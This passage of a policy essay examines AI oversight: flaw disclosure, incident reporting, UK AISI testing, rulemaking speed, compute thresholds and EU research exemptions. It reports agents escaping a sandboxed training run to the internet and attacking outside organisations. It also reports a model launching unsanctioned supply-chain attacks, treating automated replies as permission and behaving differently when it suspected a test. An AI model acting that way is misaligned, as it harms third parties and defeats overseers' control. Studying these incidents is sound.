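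Longpre and a partly different group proposed a fuller system in 2025. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and companies would run reporting programmes that gave those researchers legal protection. A central office would pass each report to every developer it might affect, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's. Many companies already invite selected outsiders to test their models or pay rewards for reports of certain flaws, but a company that chooses who tests its models and what they may report can avoid the questions it least wants to answer.

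Incident reporting extends the same idea from flaws to accidents. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, lets companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Large developers must report within 15 days, according to Gadinis. The FRONTIER Act would shorten this to 72 hours. It would also accept reports from the public, but would require officials to read only those from developers. Congress would get an anonymous, aggregated report each year, which outsiders could not use to check a company's account of a particular incident.

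A full correction process would go further. Suppose a biologist notices that a developer's safety report relied on an outdated test of a model's knowledge of viruses. She files an objection, which appears with its date on a public list. A named person at the developer has 30 days to answer. If the developer agrees, it repeats the test and amends the report, leaving the old version visible. If it disagrees, its reply is published beside the objection, where customers, journalists and courts can read both. The biologist doesn't need a licence to object, and no official has to decide who is right.

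The process has drawbacks. Some objections will be mistaken or malicious, and someone must separate them from the valid ones. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps criminals until the company fixes the safeguard. AI models are harder to fix than ordinary software because blocking one harmful request often leaves dozens of rephrasings that still work. Disclosure programmes therefore have to hold back some details, sometimes for much longer than 90 days.

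### Judging institutions by how they correct mistakes

The argument for open correction draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1945 he argued that political thinkers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule, the question they had asked since Plato. The physicist David Deutsch has developed this into a general test that judges institutions mainly by how easy they make it to detect and remove bad policies, and much less by how well they choose good ones in advance.

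The argument starts from the claim that no expert body is reliably right, least of all about AI, which changes every few months. Better experts make fewer mistakes, but they still make some, and nobody can tell beforehand which of their confident judgments will be wrong. People outside the body will often know something it missed, but they can help only if it publishes its reasons and has to answer criticism. An institution that exposes and corrects its mistakes quickly may therefore do less harm than one that makes fewer mistakes but defends them for years.

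For example, suppose an expert panel that works in private is wrong in 5% of its decisions and takes 24 months to correct each error. Each decision then leads to an average of 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months of uncorrected error. An open process that is wrong in 15% of its decisions but corrects each error in one month averages 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 months. If harm builds up at a constant rate until a mistake is corrected, the open process does one eighth as much harm.

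On this view, everyone's judgment should be open to challenge, including that of people with a licence, a professorship or government approval. An auditor's report and a regulator's reasons for holding back a model should be as open to objection as the company's own claims. This is compatible with having a regulator, but not one that works in secret, whose decisions can't be overturned by evidence, or that punishes people who show it was wrong.

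### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The calculation depends on harm building up gradually, and some of the harms that worry governments would not. A developer can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a candid correction the following week won't undo the deaths. Suppose one wrong decision in 100 leads immediately to such a disaster. The private panel then causes 5 disasters in every 10,000 decisions and the open process causes 15. Fast correction prevents none of them, so the private panel is safer because it is right more often.

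Defenders of open correction reply that small failures often come before large ones, and that a public record of near misses gives people a chance to act on them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and outsiders could study the episode because the companies disclosed it. Defenders also argue that a closed panel may lose its advantage in accuracy as its tests go out of date and nobody can object, and that delay can cause irreversible harm too, as when patients die waiting for a medicine.

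None of these answers covers a disaster that arrives without warning. To help prevent one, criticism has to come before the decision to release a model. A developer could publish a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a release is acceptably safe, and give outsiders a month to challenge it. Trade secrets and dangerous details would limit what the developer could reveal, and a month is a long time in this industry. The developer could also release the model despite a devastating objection, unless someone had the power to make it wait.

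A supporter of open correction can accept such a power if it is easy to correct. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly meet this condition. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts.

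## Whether a public body can know enough and move fast enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary who suspended a model would have to defend the order at a hearing against a developer whose engineers know the model far better. Critics of regulation expect officials to lose most such arguments or to act too late. Britain's testing team has been working for about three years, so there is some evidence on both complaints.

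### People and money

Britain offers the best evidence that a public body can be competent in this field. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It has also hired from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The government made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The October budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

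Congress gave the American centre at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, about a ninth of the British institute's regular budget. The House bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The EU AI Office had about 60 employees in 2024 and planned for more than 140, but that total includes lawyers and policy staff.

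None of the three can match company pay. In 2025 the British institute advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. The general American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, though agencies can pay some experts more under special authorities. The EU office recruited technical specialists on fixed-term contracts and standard Commission pay. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, ten times the American centre's annual budget. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, according to figures Prabhakar and colleagues collected.

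That last comparison exaggerates the problem, since most of the investment pays for building and selling AI, and testing a model takes far fewer people than making one. The British institute's recruitment suggests that some good researchers will accept a large pay cut for interesting work and early access to models. But if the institute divided its hundred technical staff evenly among the seven research areas it gives as examples, which range from cyberattacks to the ways AI might influence people, each area would have only about 14. Nguyen and colleagues consider the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and find that these people have increasingly moved into private companies.

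### What the testers may see

Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can demand access to a closed model. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). According to Nguyen and colleagues, voluntary access is usually at the company's discretion, requires testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and must be arranged again for each release.

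Voluntary access can still be extensive. When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it could read the model's full chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. OpenAI also let the institute switch off the filters that normally block hacking. With the filters on, a tester learns how well they work, but little about what the model would do if someone got round them.

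Public bodies can estimate how long they have to act by comparing open models, which anyone can test without permission, with earlier closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the institute finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model in September, it should expect an open model with similar ability to be available for anyone to download between January and April.

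### Why tests wear out

A test can no longer measure improvement once models pass it every time, a problem researchers call saturation. If one model scores 99% and its successor scores 100%, the test can't show whether the successor is slightly better or ten times better.

This has happened quickly in hacking. The British institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network designed with security in mind and has no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12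 attempts, so the institute's hardest test was close to saturation when it published the first results. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Those 12 successes came with the safeguards off, no security team defending the network, and a setup error that gave the model a head start. They may also partly reflect chance. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't rule out a true success rate of around 80%. Nguyen and colleagues complain that the uncertainty in test results often goes unreported.

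The uncertainty matters more when the worry is a rare disaster. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a widely used model may carry out millions of tasks a day. The institute has published a tool, optstop, that directs computing to tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose results have settled. This reduces the computing needed, but a few dozen runs still provide little information about very rare events.

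Results also go out of date when developers update a model or users connect it to new software that lets it do more. The testing tools can become outdated too. When the institute searched GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that the model had recognised a simulation, its tools sometimes missed them because the reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The institute seems frank about these problems. It told the British prime minister in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

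### What public testers have found

The most striking public result so far concerns a model's conduct more than its ability. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would attack outsiders while working on an ordinary assignment. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

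The researchers used an automated process to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each, the model had to solve a hard hacking exercise with stated limits. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the network, the websites and the people. OpenAI's filters were off throughout.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs hit their time limit before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have given higher figures.

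The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions evidently help a great deal, but with only 49 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. With the original instructions, the model asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of these ten scenarios. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

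The main weakness is that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, and it sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues doubt that the suspicion explains everything, because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real. It also claimed to find mistakes in the simulation that weren't there, and once decided that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and must be fake. Still, Souly and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase between models comes from this suspicion. The scenarios were also designed to tempt the model and covered one narrow kind of misconduct. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, where OpenAI's filters would probably block many attacks. It is better evidence that the newer model was more willing to break the rules than the older ones.

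At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The AI Security Institute separately tested whether the model would keep to its instructions, and did so before the public release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). However, the results in OpenAI's launch document came from an earlier, less realistic version of the test, and the institute published the improved version on 28 September. The institute had no power to delay the launch while it improved the simulation.

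Public testers sometimes find nothing alarming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and confirmed none. A body that needed alarming results to justify its budget might have been slower to publish this finding.

The AI Security Institute's worst episode was an accident in its own testing. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions came from a few connected behaviours and included deceiving people who maintain public software, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic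 models hacking during testing* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and not told them explicitly what they must not do online.

Government testers can make the same mistakes as companies. But they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account of what had happened. Less than two months after news of the incident broke in August, the institute had based the new test of GPT-6 Astra on it. That was fast, and it required no new law or regulation.

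### How long a rule takes

Writing a binding rule is much slower. An American agency first needs authority from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license AI models, because the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political importance. Once authorised, an agency follows a procedure called notice and comment, which dates from 1946.

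| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| The agency drafts a proposal and estimates costs and benefits | No limit; often a year or more |
| The White House reviews a significant proposal | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| The public comments | 30 to 60 days |
| The agency answers the important comments and revises the rule | No limit |
| The White House reviews the final version | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
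| The agency waits before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Companies challenge the rule in court | Often a year or more |

If the White House took all the time it is allowed both times, the stages with fixed lengths would take about ten months for a major rule, and the agency would also need time to write the rule and answer the comments. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant rules and found that they took about four years on average from start to finish, with the slowest taking nearly 14. It later found that 58 workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. These were difficult rules. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined a much broader set and found that agencies usually finish fairly promptly once they have published a proposal, but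 rules for frontier AI would probably be among the difficult ones.

The government delayed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the early summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra was out by late September, and the British institute published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. That is roughly one new model every two and a half months from a single company. If that pace continued, OpenAI would release about 19 more models in the time it took to make a rule, assuming the rule took four years.

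Courts can add further delay. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but they still give weight to its technical judgment. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions about waste storage and told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A regulator that found a model too dangerous to release could rely on that decision, but it would also have to show its reasoning. In 2024 the Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered one important objection adequately. An AI regulator whose evidence came from a test with a known setup error would need a strong justification for relying on it. Another 2024 decision lets a company challenge a rule within six years of being harmed by it, so a new AI company could challenge a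 rule issued before the company was founded.

Mark and Scher consider these procedures the largest legal obstacle to approving AI models before release. But a rule need not change with every model, so the comparison with release dates can mislead. A law requiring developers to test for hacking ability and report the results would have applied equally well to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while a rule requiring a passing grade on a specific cyber range would have been out of date within months.

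### Ways to move faster

Legislators can therefore put a broad duty in the law and leave the details to guidance. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974. Employers must protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, and approved codes of practice describe how. An employer may ignore a code, but after an accident it must show that it met the duty in some other way. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, similarly principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. If models saturated Zero Energy, such a regulator could name a harder test in new guidance the following week.

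The drawback is that a developer may not learn what "reasonable" testing meant until a court rules, and this uncertainty will be harder on a small company with few lawyers than on Google. American agencies can also issue guidance without a comment period, but judges strike it down if the agency enforces it like a binding rule. Congress would have to give the guidance some definite legal effect, perhaps by requiring a developer that departs from it to prove that its own methods are as good.

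Emergency orders are the fastest remedy. American agencies may skip the comment period if they have "good cause", which courts interpret narrowly. In November 2021 the workplace safety agency used a separate emergency power to require large employers to have staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. An AI law could avoid this problem by specifying exactly when an official may suspend a model. Officials would still need good testing and reporting to use the power well.

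Sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless someone renews it, do more to remove outdated rules than to speed up rulemaking. A requirement to use a particular test might lapse after 18 months, which would force the regulator to consider whether the test still measured anything. But useful rules can expire too. The US federal programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, despite wide support, because the Senate didn't pass an extension in time. Sunset clauses are safer for technical details that a regulator can renew itself than for the regulator's basic powers.

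Exemptions from pay limits would help with staffing, and some American financial regulators already pay above the general federal scale. If the American centre hired 100 engineers at a total cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year on them, which is five times its 2026 budget but half of what Obernolte proposed. The salaries would still be well below the best company offers, so the centre would also need to offer what seems to attract people to the British institute, including early access to models and enough computing power to test them.

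Fees could pay for this without an annual budget fight. If five frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, they would cover Obernolte's $100 million, and each would pay a small sum beside the cost of training a frontier model. Companies already contribute voluntarily in Britain. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new government biosecurity laboratory, twice the £100 million the government has promised. A company that dislikes a finding can't withhold a fee set by law, as it could a gift. Drug companies in the United States have paid such fees since 1992.

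### Evidence that would settle it

Public bodies have shown that they can run good tests, but less is known about whether their tests predict what happens after release. Testers could find out by sealing their forecasts before each launch and opening them a year later. They might estimate the chance that criminals will use the model in a serious attack, or that one of its agents will break into an outside system. Comparing the forecasts with the incidents would show how often the testers missed a danger or raised a false alarm. If the company's own staff and an independent group made forecasts about the same model, the comparison would also show whether officials know less than either group.

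The value of greater access is easier to measure. One team could test a model through the ordinary public service while another tested it with its reasoning visible and its filters off. If both found the same problems over several releases, a legal right to deeper access would matter less than its supporters think.

Four dates help show how quickly oversight works: when testers got access to a model, when they reported a problem, when the developer fixed it, and when the public could use the model. Voluntary testing produces some of these dates, but companies and testers seldom publish all of them. The EU AI Office, which has legal powers, could provide them for its own cases. A few completed cases would show whether it can get from access to a fix before the developer has replaced the model.

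## Whether research can be overseen before there is a product

Pre-release testing begins once a model is finished, but several of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still training or testing the models.

### Harm without a release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in OpenAI's training runs and tests at the time. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got onto the public internet from a training run that should have given it only a stored copy of the web.

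Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staff tried out a model built for long tasks. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A rule that requires only a test before release would therefore not cover some of what a company learns from internal use, and would do nothing about the risk during that use.

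OpenAI has halted training twice. In August it announced that it had paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the September incident it stopped the affected run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the wider halt came hours after another disclosure, that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. Some had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

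These events documented harm before release, which had previously been mostly a forecast. They also showed that a leading developer can stop training and restart within a couple of weeks. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when it was safe to continue. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will. Asked in September about a slowdown, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

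Congress reacted quickly to the Hugging Face incident, which prompted Ted Lieu's bill on emergency shutdowns (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

In an emergency, a company can act much faster than an official. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. A regulator is unlikely to issue an order within an hour, so it could more usefully check in advance that the alarm works and that someone has the authority to stop the run. Legal duties might also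 help companies that already monitor carefully. According to eWeek, monitoring requires 20% more computing during development, and without such duties a rival could avoid that expense.

### Why research is harder to oversee than products

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A regulator that approves a training run in advance must therefore rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

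Research is also hard to separate from a laboratory's other work. Engineers train many small models, rewrite software and try out ideas, and a single experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. An inspector can count finished products, but would struggle to identify a dangerous experiment among a thousand others.

Research results are also much harder to recall than products. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues were withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Mark and Scher recount that one paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy seems to have worked in that case, but a small group of scientists had chosen it themselves in wartime, and most of the underlying physics was already public.

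### What the EU exempts

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 explains both exemptions by saying that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

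The first exemption depends on purpose, and Pistillo (2025) reads it narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled laboratory work and research aimed at a product. By that analogy, training a model to misbehave so that scientists can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but making a company's training process more efficient would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a method discovered out of curiosity may end up in a company's next product.

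The second exemption depends on timing, but a company that intends to sell its model in Europe can't treat the whole training run as exempt. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. According to the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers can often foresee this at the planning stage because they have to reserve computers long before a large run. The duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks also covers development before release.

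The law is least clear about a model that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a company might never release a model it used only for research. Pistillo argues that the EU's AI Act can apply once a company builds a general-purpose model into a system and uses that system itself in the EU. But Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An American company whose staff in California used an unreleased model only to design its successor might therefore escape the Act.

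It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applied to the September incident. The agent was in a training run, which Article 2(8) would normally exempt. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and the agent did reach the real internet, but that exception seems to have been written for deliberate trials rather than escapes. If OpenAI later put the same model on the European market, the duties that cover development might still apply.

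### What other laws count

A law on research needs some event or measurement that determines when it applies. Legislators have mostly chosen the release of a model, the computing power used to train it, or the size of the company.

| Law or bill | What brings it into effect | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; the strictest duties normally start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notice to the Commission and management of large-scale risks |
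| California's SB 53 | Starting to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; large companies have more duties | Incident reports; large companies also send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Starting to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; duties increase with revenue and spending | Incident reports; large companies also report catastrophic risks from internal use |
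| Warner's September bill | For the testing duty, a planned release | Access for testers 45 days before release |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a law covers an incident. California requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lists any "loss of control" as a critical incident.

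### From notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in control over training runs. At first, developers would have to tell the government before starting a large run. As models became more dangerous, developers would also have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected abilities and risks, the protection of its weights and the plans for testing it. Outside assessors could review the safety case. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

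Governments could enforce oversight by restricting access to advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported run, and the auditor could detect this without seeing what the chip was computing.

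The first stage would take little extra work, because a company has already planned its run in detail and would only have to share some of the plan. Few companies would be affected, and Belfield expects each to carry out only one or two frontier runs a year. Officials would at least know where to look if something went wrong. The second stage requires more judgment, and OpenAI's experience in September shows how it can fail. OpenAI already had a safety case, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case also assumed that monitoring would catch any successful attempt.

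A regulator might have accepted both assumptions, or an outside reviewer might have asked for proof that the network was sealed and found the gap before the agent did. The value of a safety case therefore depends on whether anyone tests its assumptions.

Approval before a training run is the hardest to justify, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have better evidence if they gave permission in steps. A developer might have to stop after a quarter of the planned computation, test the partly trained model and get permission to continue. Belfield envisages independent tests throughout training, which would make this possible. But each stop would leave expensive computers idle unless the company had other work for them, and a slow regulator could add weeks to every run.

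### What an efficiency gain does to a threshold

Belfield's scheme uses computing power to decide which training runs need oversight, because a developer can estimate it in advance. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

Suppose five companies can each train a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and that their methods need the amounts of computation shown below. The figures and the efficiency gains are invented.

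| Company | Operations needed today | After a fourfold gain | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| B | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| C | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| D | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| E | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
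| **Models above 10<sup>26</sup>** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Models above 10<sup>25</sup>** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> covers all five models in the table today. It would cover two if training became four times as efficient and none if it became ten times as efficient, although the models would be as dangerous as before. If efficiency doubled every year, the fourfold gain would take two years and the tenfold gain about three years and four months. Officials would have to cut the threshold to a quarter, 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, to keep all five covered after a fourfold gain. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it would still cover all five after either gain.

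The leading companies would probably use the efficiency gain to train better models with as much computation as before, and so would remain above the threshold. The law would no longer cover the companies behind them, which could now reproduce last year's abilities with computation below the threshold. That matters a great deal if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, and much less if the main worry is what the most advanced model of the day might do. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier models, but a threshold that tracked a fixed danger would have to fall. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods improved significantly.

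Some laws are easier to adjust than others. The European Commission must change the EU threshold when technology requires it, and can apply the strictest duties to a capable model below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider more efficient training, but they can only raise the threshold. Under Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

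Measuring a model's abilities directly would avoid the problem, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own safety framework doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. But a developer can't measure those abilities before training the model. A law could use computing power to decide who must give notice, and test results to decide what they must do next.

### Defining self-improvement

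Some politicians want to restrict research that uses AI to build better AI. Companies already rely on such automation for part of their work. Pistillo cites OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, which the company said that month it had met. This research is hard to restrict by law because the automation increases gradually, from tidying code to choosing experiments, with no obvious point at which self-improvement begins.

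Companies have set capability thresholds for their own use. One of Anthropic's is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". That is easier to picture than "recursive self-improvement", but people could still disagree about which tasks such a researcher does and how well a model must do them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the lack of an agreed way to evaluate self-improvement or loss of control. It also criticises the framework under review for leaving the government's testing centre to devise one later with the companies being measured.

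A vague boundary does more harm in a criminal ban, like the one Ro Khanna plans, than in a reporting duty. An engineer who might go to prison needs to know exactly what is illegal, but a rough definition may be good enough if a wrong guess only leads to an unnecessary report. Lorica sees some merit in requiring laboratories to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies first offer a model to the public for three to nine months, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

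### Papers, code and weights

In the United States, a regulator could probably control a training run more easily than the publication of what researchers learned from it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. He won in two courts, but the case ended without a binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does.

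Secrecy rules for AI research would face a stricter test. Courts call a government ban on publication a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons information, as a precedent. Even under that law, the government won only a temporary ban in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

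Mark and Scher argue that a licence to release a model would have a better chance of being upheld, because the law could give the developer procedural safeguards. Computing thresholds face a problem, because American law probably lets the government regulate the largest training runs but strongly protects papers that explain how to get the same result from a smaller one.

### Universities and open models

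Lowering a threshold to keep up with gains in efficiency would eventually affect researchers with little money. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then cost about $140 million, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> about $14 million. Few universities could pay for either. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates language as general-purpose from about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would cost only about $140,000.

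A university that trained such a model purely for research could rely on Article 2(6) while it kept the model in the laboratory. It might lose the exemption if it posted the weights online for others to check its results. Pistillo cites legal scholars who doubt that a publicly released model still has research as its sole purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns scientists who assume that the Act concerns only companies. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* reports that the Commission has received requests for clearer guidance on the research exemptions.

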